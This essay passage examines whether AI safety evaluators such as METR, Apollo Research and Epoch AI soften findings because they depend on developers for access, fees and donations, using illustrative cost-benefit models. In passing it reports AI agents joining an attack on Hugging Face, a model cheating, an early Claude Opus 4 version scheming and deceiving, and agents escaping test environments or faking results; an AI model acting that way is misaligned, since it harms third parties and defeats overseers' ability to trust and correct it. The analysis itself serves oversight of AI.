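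Weak evidence about a side issue can also be an early warning. Northgate, the invented evaluator, might have heard about the nine-day monitoring gap from one employee while studying something else. It might also have been unable to confirm whether a backup was running. Under METR's rule, Northgate could in good faith leave the gap out of its report.

By avoiding comparisons, METR kept readers from seeing which company was furthest behind. Comparisons would help a regulator with few inspectors decide where to send them first, and would give a company that expected to come last on monitoring a reason to improve it before the next assessment. There are also decent arguments against them. If some companies shared more revealing information than others, the most open one could look the worst, and ranking capabilities might encourage the race that METR worries about. But the footnote describes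 avoiding comparisons as part of how METR managed its relationships, and mentions neither argument. METR can compare models when it has tested them in the same way, as it did a month later with GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating.

### Does METR's defense hold?

METR says it stands by its claims and conclusions "even in light of these considerations." It says the omitted claims were weakly supported and marginal, and that the redactions it didn't mention would not have changed its view of the risk.

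METR's approach has much in its favor. It published its main finding even though it was bad news for all four companies. It also volunteered the admission, which it could have left out without anyone noticing. METR has committed to disclosing in each assessment any conflict of interest it could not remove, and here it did so in enough detail for critics to use against it.

METR is vouching only for what it published, which doesn't resolve doubts about what it left out. It judged which omissions mattered while needing the goodwill of the companies that benefited from them, and outsiders can't repeat that judgment.

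If METR judged honestly, its account of the risk at those four companies is probably sound. The report is a poor guide to which of them was careless, because METR tried not to invite that comparison. The silent exit also makes the report unreliable as evidence about the industry as a whole.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026), covering March to June, gave supporters a less guarded account. It said that the depth of access had allowed METR to put a limit on the risk "without the caveats needed by previous projects". It linked to the full report but did not mention the silent exit or the omitted claims. A donor who read only the update would have thought the assessment more complete than METR had said it was.

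### What METR and Apollo promise about communication

In August 2025, METR (2025) explained how it had presented a study in which experienced programmers worked more slowly when they could use AI tools. Many of its researchers believed that AI was advancing quickly and suspected that the slowdown would not hold for other kinds of work or for later models. They considered emphasizing a more robust result, that the programmers had overestimated how much AI helped them. METR still put the slowdown in the title of its main chart. It reasoned that playing down the result would mislead people if its researchers were overestimating AI, and that without that title, readers who saw only the chart would invent their own interpretation.

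METR said that it generally puts accuracy, integrity and rigor first, "even when that means giving up opportunities to have more influence." It also called the freedom to publish without intellectual property or profit constraints a key benefit of being an independent nonprofit. That was easy to say about this study, which did not rely on any company's secrets. In the Frontier Risk Report, METR faced a different pressure, from companies that might resent a result. The 2025 guidance covers readers who might misunderstand a result, but not this pressure.

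Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) focuses more on who should see a result at all. Apollo decides how widely to share each project based on its benefits and dangers, a practice it calls differential publishing. Every new project starts at the most secret level, and anyone who wants to share it more widely has to justify doing so. Apollo's reason is that some of its research could be dangerous in the wrong hands, which is plausible for an organization that studies how models deceive people. But secrecy by default also makes it harder to notice when Apollo has withheld something for another reason.

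Apollo promises to communicate its findings truthfully, directly and accurately to governments, industry and the public. It refuses work that would misrepresent its results and payment that depends on the outcome. These rules are firmer than METR's discussion of trade-offs, but Apollo's published norms do not include METR's promise to disclose remaining conflicts in each report. Neither organization says what it will do when a true and relevant finding would endanger its access. METR's footnote is a better guide to that than the stated policies, because it describes what METR did.

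### The criticism they published anyway

Evaluators that depend on AI developers have still published a good deal of unwelcome criticism of them. The table lists the main criticisms published since 2025, many of them from METR's own list of publications.

| Date | Evaluator | Criticism | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | METR | It had relatively little time to test OpenAI's o3 | Testing conditions |
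| May 2025 | Apollo Research | Anthropic should not release an early version of Claude Opus 4 | Release decision |
| March 2026 | METR | Anthropic's monitoring of its agents had several new weaknesses | Safeguards |
| May 2026 | METR | Anthropic's evidence about automated research did not adequately support its conclusion | Evidence |
| June 2026 | METR | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated unusually often | Model behavior |
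| August 2026 | METR and Redwood Research | About 700 OpenAI agents joined an attack on Hugging Face | Model behavior |
| October 2026 | METR and Redwood Research | OpenAI's monitoring of its agents had a number of new weaknesses | Safeguards |
| November 2026 | METR | Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold | Risk estimate |

METR's complaint about o3 was mild. It said it had done the evaluation in a relatively short time and expected that more effort would have drawn better performance from the model. METR thus warned readers that the results were a low estimate without accusing OpenAI of anything.

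METR's May 2026 review, published about three months after the model's release, was much tougher. Besides objecting to the staff survey, METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no" and had overlooked how much AI might speed up research before automating it completely. With only Anthropic's evidence, METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low. It still agreed because of evidence that had emerged since the release, including its own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated research in a key field. METR also published a second version of the review to cover the corrections it expected Anthropic to make.

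The Hugging Face investigation shows the benefits and drawbacks of a good relationship with a developer. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked for the investigation. The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, six of which resembled questions METR had proposed for such inquiries. OpenAI requested the seventh, whether the nature of the test had contributed to the agents' misbehavior. The question was fair, and the answer was partly yes, because an estimated 30 to 40% of the target programs were impossible to break into in the intended way. But it was also the question most likely to shift some of the blame away from the model.

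The agreement excluded questions about whether the behavior was part of a wider pattern, how it had arisen in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, and whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs were any good. Wijk and colleagues could therefore describe the agents' actions in detail but say little about OpenAI's. They listed these exclusions in the report. The limits on this report did not prevent METR from discussing the wider subject elsewhere. A month later, its president, Chris Painter, gave the US Senate written testimony that covered industry-wide patterns as well as the incident.

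Within those limits, the investigators got more access by asking for it. OpenAI had planned for them to spend two days on its premises and first gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of intrusion. That search could miss agents that used the message board without attacking anyone. After Wijk and colleagues noted gaps in their second draft, OpenAI invited them back and provided a broader set, chosen by a simple search for agents that had accessed the board. This brought the total to about 1,300. An evaluator on bad terms with OpenAI might never have received the additional transcripts.

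But the investigators also acknowledged that two considerations influenced their decisions during drafting, editing and redaction. One was the need for good relations with companies, which METR had already stated. The other was that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate the next serious incident. The first is close to self-interest and the second is a strategic argument about what would make AI safer, but the investigators did not try to separate them. They also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. In June, by contrast, METR had said that OpenAI's review of its GPT-5.6 Sol report led to no change in tone.

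One commenter on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, argued that nobody should call *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* independent "in any sense", because OpenAI could redact it and could refuse to invite the same people next time. The commenter praised the investigators and blamed OpenAI for the terms. "In any sense" goes too far, since a report that OpenAI fully controlled would hardly have described hundreds of its agents knowingly joining an attack outside their assigned tasks. But the commenter is right that OpenAI got credit for an independent investigation while keeping its own conduct largely outside it.

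Most of the published criticism is about models, evidence, tests and safeguards, and much less is about whether a developer should have released a model or whether its managers behaved responsibly. Even when METR criticized Anthropic's reasoning, in May and in November, it agreed that the risk had been low. There are innocent explanations for this. The risk may really have been low, and METR describes its job as supplying evidence so that the public, governments and companies can make informed decisions. Evaluators are also better qualified to judge a survey than a business decision.

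Dependence would produce much the same pattern. A company can fix a flawed survey or a weak monitor and thank the evaluator for finding it, but advice not to release a model threatens its revenue. These criticisms show that dependent evaluators don't publish only what pleases developers, but not what an evaluator would publish if it thought a finished model too dangerous and the developer wanted to release it anyway. The closest case is Apollo's advice on an early version of Claude Opus 4. Apollo found that this version schemed and deceived so often that it advised Anthropic not to release it, even internally. Anthropic published that advice in its system card, the document describing a model's tests, when it released a later version.

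## What criticism has cost, and how that risk affects a decision to publish

Apollo Research kept working with Anthropic after advising against that release, and tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 a few months later. It could not have been sure beforehand that the work would continue. An evaluator with an unflattering finding has to guess whether the developer will work with it again, and even a small chance of exclusion may persuade it to leave the finding out of a report.

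### A model of the decision

Let B be the benefit of publishing a finding, V the value of future access to the developer, and p the added chance of losing that access because of publication. An evaluator that weighs only these things will publish when

B > p × V

The numbers in this model are invented. Suppose that Northgate, the evaluator that learned of a nine-day gap in a developer's monitoring, values publishing at 10 and future access at 200. If its director thinks publication adds 3 percentage points to the risk of exclusion, the expected loss is 0.03 × 200 = 6, which is less than the benefit, so Northgate publishes. If she thinks it adds 8 points, the expected loss is 16, and she cuts the sentence about the gap. The threshold is the benefit divided by the value of access, which here is 5 percentage points. Nobody can reliably tell a 3% risk from an 8% one, so her choice may depend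 on her temperament or on how friendly the developer sounded in a recent call.

This can happen if the director believes the developer might mind the criticism, even if the developer has threatened no one and doesn't mind.

Organizations should be willing to take more risk to publish more important findings. With a benefit of 100, Northgate would publish at any risk below 50%. But a more important finding will probably also anger the developer more. If it is ten times as valuable to the public and ten times as likely to end the relationship, the director will make the same decision as she would for the less important finding.

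She can also change the wording. Suppose the blunt version of the finding has a benefit of 10 and a 3% risk, for a net gain of 4. A gentler version has a benefit of 8 and a 1% risk, for a net gain of 6. Northgate will print the gentler version, though it would have printed the blunt one if that were the only version. Fear of losing access should therefore produce many softened sentences for every finding that goes unpublished, and outsiders will struggle to tell a softened sentence from a careful one.

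V may stand for prestige and interesting work, or for the good that future findings would do. A director who withholds a finding to protect that public good will think she is being responsible rather than timid. But she should ask whether Northgate would publish those future findings. If it would drop half of them for the same reason, future access might be worth only 100 to the public. An 8% risk of losing access then means an expected loss of 8, and she should publish after all.

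Reports can also soften without anyone changing their mind, because developers choose their evaluators. Suppose two evaluators are equally good at finding problems, but one publishes nine of every ten unflattering findings and the other publishes five. A developer that moves its work from the first to the second will cut published criticism by 44%, and the second evaluator's staff could still truthfully say that nobody had ever pressured them.

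OpenAI chose METR and Apollo for its November 2026 pilots although both had published criticism of developers, which doesn't fit a crude version of this theory. Mowshowitz thought all four evaluators were good picks, but he was less sure how to classify Goodfire's part. It looked to him a lot like contract work, because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use the findings to improve safety. Goodfire will also publish some findings. Still, a developer can limit criticism by choosing mild projects as well as by choosing mild evaluators.

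### What silence is worth to a reader

Readers have to decide how to interpret a report that mentions no serious problem. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 20% of 1,000 models have a serious problem, and that the evaluator detects 80% of these problems and never raises a false alarm. Of the 200 models with a serious problem, the evaluator detects 160 and misses 40.

If the evaluator publishes every problem it detects, 840 models get a clean report and 40 of them have a serious problem, so a clean report lowers the chance of a problem from 20% to about 5%. If it publishes only half of what it detects, 920 models get a clean report. Of these, 120 have a problem (the 40 it missed and the 80 it didn't publish), so the chance is still about 13%.

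| Share of detected problems the evaluator publishes | Chance of a serious problem after a clean report |
|---|---|
| All | 5% |
| Three quarters | 9% |
| Half | 13% |
| A quarter | 17% |
| None | 20% |

A reader who assumes everything was published, when only half was, will underestimate the risk by a factor of nearly three. Checking the report for false statements would not reveal the mistake.

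Hidden findings, like silent exits, weaken reassuring reports much more than worrying ones, and developers with nothing to hide lose the most. They spend staff time and reveal secrets to an outside evaluator, then get a clean report that skeptics can dismiss. A developer that wants people to believe favorable findings about its models therefore has a selfish reason to let evaluators publish unfavorable ones.

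### Helen Toner's paper

Real values of p are hard to find. In the most famous case of a developer's chief executive reacting to published criticism, the critic was a board member, not an evaluator. Helen Toner, a Georgetown University researcher on OpenAI's board, and several colleagues published *Decoding Intentions* in October 2023. It describes how AI companies can use costly words and actions to show that they are serious about safety. According to The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*, the paper criticized the hype that ChatGPT had generated and the "race to the bottom" in safety that it may have triggered. The paper also praised Anthropic for initially deciding not to release its chatbot, Claude.

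Altman met Toner to discuss the paper, according to New York Times reporting recounted by Futurism. Toner later said he also "started lying to other board members" to push her off the board (Fortune, 2024). A source familiar with the events similarly told the New Yorker that Altman had played directors off against each other to get rid of her. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

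In November the board dismissed Altman. He was back within five days, and Toner left the board. In an interview covered by ITPro's *Former OpenAI exec claims ‘toxic atmosphere’ and ‘outright lying’ prompted Altman coup*, Toner said that two executives had told the board of "psychological abuse" and that, after years of innocuous-sounding explanations, the four directors who voted Altman out could no longer believe what he told them. Given these other reasons for the dismissal, it would be wrong to conclude that Toner lost her seat over a paper, or that Altman lost his job over his reaction to it.

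A director also has duties to the organization that an outside evaluator doesn't, so a chief executive has better grounds to object when a director criticizes it in print. The episode is therefore weak evidence about the risks evaluators run, but it does suggest that an unfavorable comparison with a rival can hurt a company. Toner's paper made such a comparison about OpenAI, though it revealed no secrets and no dangerous flaw in a model. METR tried to avoid such comparisons in its Frontier Risk Report.

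### OpenAI's subpoenas

The Midas Project and Encode need no access to OpenAI's models, so V is close to zero for them and the model predicts that they will speak freely, as they did. In 2025 they found that criticism can be expensive for reasons other than lost access.

At least seven nonprofits that had criticized OpenAI received subpoenas, orders to hand over evidence, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). The nonprofits called the demands too broad and thought OpenAI was trying to intimidate them. Tyler Johnston is the founder and only employee of The Midas Project, which produced *The OpenAI Files*, a 50-page account of how OpenAI had changed since its early days. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) reports that on the evening of August 19, Johnston's roommate told him a man was at their door with legal documents.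 A sheriff's deputy came to the home of Nathan Calvin of Encode as he and his wife were sitting down to dinner.

OpenAI's explanation was its legal fight with Elon Musk, a co-founder who had left and was suing the company. In counterclaims filed that April, OpenAI (2025) alleged that Musk had made it "his project to take down OpenAI". Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said publicly that Encode had sided with Musk early in the case and that OpenAI wanted to know about conflicts of interest or ties to competitors. According to The Decoder, Kwon said that OpenAI was not suing Encode or Calvin, and that sending a sheriff's deputy was standard procedure.

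The explanation is most convincing for Encode, which had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments. A company may fairly ask whether its opponent is paying for such a brief. The subpoena asked for documents about any role Musk had in founding Encode, and for communications involving Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta. Calvin answered that no such documents existed (quoted by Mowshowitz in *OpenAI #15*).

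It is harder to see why OpenAI needed evidence from so many of its critics. Some of its requests were also premature. Koenig (2025) reported in *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* that on August 29 a federal magistrate judge blocked OpenAI from seeking more evidence about Musk's $97.4 billion offer for the company and any part Meta had played in it. OpenAI may still have asked in good faith, since its lawyers may have suspected a coordinated campaign where there was none. But a one-person nonprofit has to spend time and money responding to a subpoena even if the sender doesn't mean to frighten anyone. Insurers also refused to cover The Midas Project.

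These organizations still spoke out after the subpoenas. Calvin waited to tell the full story publicly until California had passed SB 53, an AI safety law that Encode supported. The nonprofits' complaints got national news coverage, so many more people heard their arguments against OpenAI than would have otherwise. A jury eventually threw out Musk's suit, according to PBS. No one knows how many smaller critics read about the deputy at Calvin's door and decided to write about something else.

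For campaigners, then, the model should also include the expected burden of a legal demand, which is the chance of receiving one multiplied by what it would take to answer it. A large organization with its own lawyers can handle that burden, but Johnston had no colleague to take over the work.

### Who has lost access

People who test released products without an agreement have long worried about retaliation. Longpre and colleagues (2024) wrote in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that companies' terms of service discouraged good-faith safety research. Some researchers feared that a company would suspend their accounts or take legal action if they did this research or released their findings. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, banned one of the paper's coauthors, the artist Reid Southen, after he reported that the generator would reproduce copyrighted film images.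 It banned him again when he opened a new account and reported more.

Midjourney is very different from the developers that METR and Apollo work with, and Southen's complaint was about copyright. But his case is unusually clear because a ban is easy to see. A developer that is tired of an established evaluator can limit its access without a ban by not inviting it next time, offering three days instead of three weeks, or saying that the engineers are too busy, and even the evaluator may not know why.

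When Anthropic named the evaluators it was working with in October 2026, Apollo wasn't among them. Outsiders can infer little from this about whether Anthropic was retaliating for Apollo's advice about Claude Opus 4 seventeen months earlier. Apollo had tested another Anthropic model in the meantime, it was about to start a large project at OpenAI, and nothing public suggests that either side was unhappy.

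There is no publicly documented case of a developer ending an established evaluator's access because of a critical report. The closest case involves a developer's own employees. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three members of its safety team. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak had been METR's technical contact. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports Korbak's claims that talking to METR was his job and that OpenAI told him in person, though not in writing, that it fired him because of how he had communicated with METR.

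OpenAI, however, said that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It did not disclose what the three had done or link the firings to METR or the Hugging Face attack. The third employee, Jasmine Wang, said that OpenAI had accused her of accessing an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting and then failed to remove it when she asked. With so few details, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI punished the three for candor or enforced an ordinary rule.

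In a joint letter, the three denied any foul play in their dealings with METR and worried that OpenAI would use the firings to justify ending its work with METR or narrowing what outside auditors could see. OpenAI kept working with METR and signed a new agreement with it about six weeks later. But the firings may still do damage that is harder to notice, by reducing what evaluators learn from the access they keep. Evaluators learn a great deal from conversations with staff, and an engineer who believes that Korbak lost his job for talking to METR will give shorter answers.

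Those conversations are less useful under the November terms anyway, because Apollo can't publish information from discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from published gossip, but it also lets the company decide whether an employee's account counts as evidence when no document supports it. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may tell readers so and explain how that limits what Apollo can conclude.

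### Why METR's access grew anyway

METR's relations with the two companies it criticized most often in 2026 got closer during the year.

| METR's criticism in 2026 | What the same developer gave METR afterwards |
|---|---|
| May: Anthropic's evidence did not adequately support its conclusion | From August, interviews and internal data on the pace of research; in October, employee-like access |
| June: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated unusually often | In August, six days on site to investigate the Hugging Face attack |
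| August: about 700 OpenAI agents joined that attack | In November, an agreement on an embedded assessment of alignment |
| October: OpenAI's monitoring of its agents had new weaknesses | In November, a preliminary agreement on another assessment of its monitoring |

The November alignment assessment covers misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, in which a model learns from rewards for success. METR will set its own priorities within that run and can test versions of the model saved during training.

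METR also gained some freedom to publish. In May, METR thanked the four companies in its Frontier Risk Report for giving it more editorial independence than in earlier evaluations. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) said that Anthropic could have vetoed the work but redacted nothing. The reviewers made minor changes to wording and method in response to Anthropic's comments, but changed no conclusions. They expected different terms in future.

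METR and Apollo published eight notable criticisms between April 2025 and November 2026, some of them with Redwood Research, and neither is known to have lost access over any of them. This record is the best evidence against the view that criticism ends access, but it is small. If each criticism carried the same independent risk of losing access, the evaluators would get through all eight without a loss 78% of the time at a 3% risk and 51% of the time at an 8% risk. Northgate's director, who needs to know whether her risk is above or below 5%, would therefore learn almost nothing from the record. Ruling out a risk of 5% or more with 95% confidence would take 59 publications in a row without a loss of access.

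The eight are also not a random sample of what evaluators found. If the evaluators behaved roughly as the model describes, they published the criticisms whose consequences they thought they could bear, and left out or softened the rest. The record is then weak evidence of what a developer would do to an evaluator that published more damaging criticism.

Some criticism may improve an evaluator's prospects. A developer that wants outsiders to vouch for it gains nothing from an evaluator that praises everything. When METR said in May that Anthropic's argument was inadequate but that the risk was very low, the criticism made the finding of very low risk more believable. For criticism of this kind, p could be negative. The same reasoning would not apply to an evaluator that found the argument inadequate and the risk high.

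*Who Funds the Watchdogs* gives an example of repeated criticism from an organization that needs less from developers. SaferAI, a nonprofit that scores companies on their safety practices, has lowered Anthropic's score three times, from 2.2 to the equivalent of 1.7 out of 5. Anthropic still ranks first among the companies SaferAI rates, which perhaps makes the lower scores easier to accept.

### Whether evaluators gained bargaining power

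Developers had stronger reasons to keep credible evaluators in 2026 than a year earlier. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the companies could no longer present the dangers of internal agents as speculation. The Decoder reported that METR had by then documented 44 incidents in which major developers' agents acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. METR and Apollo Research used the attack to argue publicly for much deeper access. They would probably have asked less publicly if they had expected developers to punish them for it.

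In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised that the company would give embedded evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, and named METR as an example. Altman responded with the same promise for OpenAI. Once one developer has made this promise, its rivals look evasive if they refuse to match it, and a developer that later ends METR's access has to explain why. Both companies were also preparing to sell shares to the public, and PBS reported that several states were investigating OpenAI over possible harm to its users. A public quarrel with a respected evaluator would be badly timed for a company in that position.

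New rules helped less. The European Union's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but, as Charnock and colleagues point out, doesn't define it. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Neither gives a particular evaluator a right to return, so a developer could replace METR with a less critical one and still say it had kept its commitments.

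The critic SE Gyges argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that it is not, partly because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has there. Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks is weak on this point, since a bank can't dismiss its supervisors. Anthropic itself says that evaluators shouldn't depend financially or operationally on the company they evaluate, yet METR's team can study Anthropic's unreleased models only for as long as Anthropic allows it. But Gyges goes too far in treating the revocation of access as if it would have no consequences for Anthropic, because removing METR after a damaging report would convince many people that the report was right.

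But bargaining power lowers only p, the risk of exclusion, and the events that lowered p also raised V, the value of the relationship. An evaluator with desks inside a developer, a team hired for the work and access to models that no other outsider can study has far more to lose than one that gets a week with a finished product. In the Northgate example, again with invented numbers, public pressure cuts the risk of exclusion from 8% to 3%, while deeper access raises the value of the relationship from 200 to 600. The expected loss from publishing rises from 16 to 18, so the director still leaves out the nine days.

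Pressure on developers can also fade faster than an evaluator's need for access. Altman made his pledge on September 12, two months after the attack on Hugging Face. When OpenAI announced its more restricted pilots in November, it presented them as fulfilling the White House Accord and didn't mention the pledge. Mowshowitz took this as a sign that the company was retreating from its promise, though he hoped he was wrong and that the pilots would lead to the access Altman had promised.

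## Fees, donations, jobs and friendships

Evaluators need money as well as access. METR refuses payment from AI developers, while Apollo Research asks them for the market price.

### Free tokens and market fees

METR relies on donations, plus a small income from a contract with the European AI Office. According to *Why donate?*, METR cannot accept donations that employees of leading AI companies make or direct. METR argues that independent funding lets it choose the most promising research and helps keep that research accurate. Unlike an evaluator that bills OpenAI, METR does not have to keep the company happy as a customer.

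The weak point of METR's rule is the free tokens METR gets from AI developers, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Gyges objects that tokens are the main product these companies sell, so an organization that accepts millions of dollars' worth of them isn't financially independent. The objection is weaker for tokens used to test a developer's model, because testing requires running the model and the developer is only covering the cost of its own inspection. But the tokens METR's engineers use to write software are a subsidy, because METR would otherwise have to buy them.

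METR could probably afford to buy the tokens that developers give it. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) estimated that each of its three main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026, or about $15 million in total. By August 2026, METR had raised commitments of about $71 million, nearly five times that amount. It plans to spend the money on studying autonomous capabilities and recursive self-improvement, evaluating monitoring systems, assessing risks and investigating incidents. Some of the commitments may cover several years. Even so, a developer that stopped giving METR tokens could slow its research but not end it, so free tokens give developers less leverage over METR than access to unreleased models does.

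Apollo Research thinks evaluators should be able to earn a living from evaluation, as inspectors do in older industries. It generally asks its clients for a fair market fee, but refuses any fee that depends on the result. It refuses grants and investments from companies it evaluates or expects to evaluate, and it keeps staff with a financial interest in a company out of that company's evaluation. According to *Funders*, Epoch AI does paid work for several developers and tries to charge at least as much as industry consultants, so that it doesn't end up subsidizing the developers.

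A fixed fee stops a developer from buying a good result, but not from hiring someone else next time. Suppose an evaluator earns $500,000 per evaluation and a developer orders four a year. A report that annoys the developer could cost the evaluator $2 million a year, even though none of its fees depended on its findings. An accounting firm with hundreds of clients can survive the loss of one, but an evaluator of the most capable models has few potential clients because only a few companies build them.

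Apollo has also changed its legal form. In January 2026 it announced that it would leave the charity that had sponsored it and become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against the owners' financial interests. Apollo called this the best way to pursue its mission of reducing extreme risks. Unlike a nonprofit, a company can raise money by selling shares. But shareholders usually want revenue to grow, and AI developers are obvious customers for tests of scheming. Apollo's norms, published two months before the change, rule out investment by the companies it evaluates but don't mention investment by those companies' shareholders.

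Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reported that Anthropic would pay the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it, while saying that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture is so large that it hardly needs the fee. It has a much bigger reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic, because in December 2025 the two companies launched a partnership to bring Anthropic's models to Accenture's business clients. An open letter with more than 100 signatories, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), would allow a fee for an evaluation as long as it didn't depend on the findings. It would not allow an embedded evaluator to have other significant commercial business with the developer, as Accenture seems to have with Anthropic.

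The published criticism doesn't show whether METR's or Apollo's rule works better. Apollo charges for its work and gave the bluntest advice of any evaluator when it told Anthropic not to release an early version of Claude Opus 4. METR takes no fees and has published more criticism than anyone. Two organizations are too few to separate the effect of payment from their other differences, and experiments on who pays auditors are better evidence.

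### OpenAI and the FrontierMath benchmark

Epoch AI is the best-documented case of a developer's money changing what a research group told the public. In November 2024 it introduced FrontierMath, a collection of original mathematics problems with contributions from more than 60 mathematicians. The leading models solved fewer than 2% of them. The problems had to stay secret because a model trained on the answers can score well without being good at mathematics, so anyone interpreting a score needs to know who has the answers.

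OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch's original paper did not mention this. On December 20, 2024, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved about 25% of the problems, and Epoch updated the paper to acknowledge OpenAI's support. Many of the mathematicians had not known whom they were working for. This became a public dispute in January 2025, after a post on LessWrong.

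Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, replied that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing OpenAI's funding and data access until around the launch of o3. He said Epoch had made a mistake and should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. Epoch had told some of them, but not systematically, that an AI company was paying, and it had never named the company. Contributors had good reason to care, since a mathematician who is happy to help the public measure AI may object to helping one developer improve it.

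Besiroglu also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems. Epoch later said that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 of them, and that Epoch was preparing a set of 50 whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. If a model had memorized answers, it should do noticeably worse on those 50. But the check is fairly crude. A model that can really solve a quarter of such problems will get about 12 of the 50 right, give or take 3, so a score of 9 could easily be chance, and only a much lower score, such as 4, would be suspicious.

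The released version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025. OpenAI had tested an earlier version, with more computing power and on a partly different set of problems, so the result doesn't show that OpenAI cheated. But Epoch did publish a much lower score than its funder had announced. Nobody has shown that OpenAI's money affected the scores, though it demonstrably affected what Epoch said about its funding.

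Epoch accepted the secrecy clause when it needed funding to build the benchmark. It now says that it is committed to disclosing any research sponsorship and data access agreements with industry, and that it considers whether it will have full editorial independence before it takes on a partner. It lists three projects for OpenAI, including a 2026 audit of FrontierMath's data, and work for Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, though it may leave out engagements worth less than $30,000. The published commitment sets no deadline for disclosure. Without one, it would have been little use to the mathematicians in 2024, because Epoch could have kept it by disclosing OpenAI's role as late as it did.

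### Donors with shares in Anthropic

An organization that refuses developers' money can still have ties to people who profit from those developers. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, had close ties to OpenAI. In 2017 it recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a nonprofit, and Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy disclosed at the time that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was also engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

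The Amodeis later left OpenAI and founded Anthropic with several colleagues. Daniela Amodei is its president and is now married to Karnofsky, who left Open Philanthropy and took a job at Anthropic in 2025. Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, which got about $1.5 million in grants from Open Philanthropy in 2022. METR was still a team within the center at the time.

Most of Coefficient's money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz invested early in Anthropic and has since moved his stake into a charitable vehicle. Bass (2026), a hostile critic, says in what he calls an audit of Anthropic's finances that the shares went to the couple's foundation, Good Ventures. He estimates that they were worth $500 million in early 2025 and more than $7.7 billion about 16 months later, and that they now make up most of the foundation's portfolio.

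Because of the transfer, Moskovitz can't spend the gains on himself. But the foundation has more to give away when Anthropic does well, so its grantees also stand to gain. Bass concludes that METR "cannot afford to disrupt that growth" and is effectively on Anthropic's payroll.

That greatly overstates the financial motive. Suppose a foundation gives an evaluator $10 million a year and holds half its assets in one developer's shares. If a damaging report lowers the share price by 2%, the foundation loses 1% of its assets. If it then cuts every grant in proportion, the evaluator loses $100,000. That is a much weaker motive than the fear of losing access or offending the foundation's staff. METR also doesn't name Coefficient or Good Ventures among its supporters, though its list ends with "many others".

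Epoch depends on Coefficient far more. It lists about $47.8 million in grants from Coefficient since June 2022, roughly 96% of all the donations for which it gives an amount. The largest, $22.7 million, arrived in October 2026. Epoch compares Anthropic's models with rival models as part of measuring AI progress, so a skeptic could fairly ask whether its main donor's Anthropic shares affect the results. Epoch also invests some of its money in AI and semiconductor companies. It reasons that if AI takes off, its work will matter most and the gains will give it more to spend. No one has produced evidence that any of this has changed an Epoch result.

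METR also has supporters with stakes in Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn, the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, led Anthropic's first funding round in 2021. Eric Schmidt, who co-founded Schmidt Sciences, also invested in that round, and the trading firm Jane Street invested later. METR thanks the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Schmidt Sciences and individuals from Jane Street. It bans donations from developers' employees, but the ban, at least as METR words it for donors, does not cover developers' investors.

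The employees may soon have much more to give. Dario Amodei wrote in January 2026 that all of Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to donate 80% of their wealth, and that its staff had pledged shares worth billions of dollars, which the company would match. Staff will be able to sell those shares far more easily once Anthropic goes public. Many of its early staff had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good and has long treated AI as a major danger, so AI safety groups can reasonably expect some of the money.

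A small campaign group that hopes for a grant from an Anthropic engineer next year may soften its criticism of the company this year, and no list of past donors would reveal it. METR's ban protects it from most of this temptation, but METR gives up what could become one of the field's largest sources of money. The ban may have a gap, because METR accepts grants from pooled funds such as Longview Philanthropy's. If an Anthropic employee gives to a pooled fund and its managers independently choose METR, it isn't obvious that the donation came "at the direction of" the employee.

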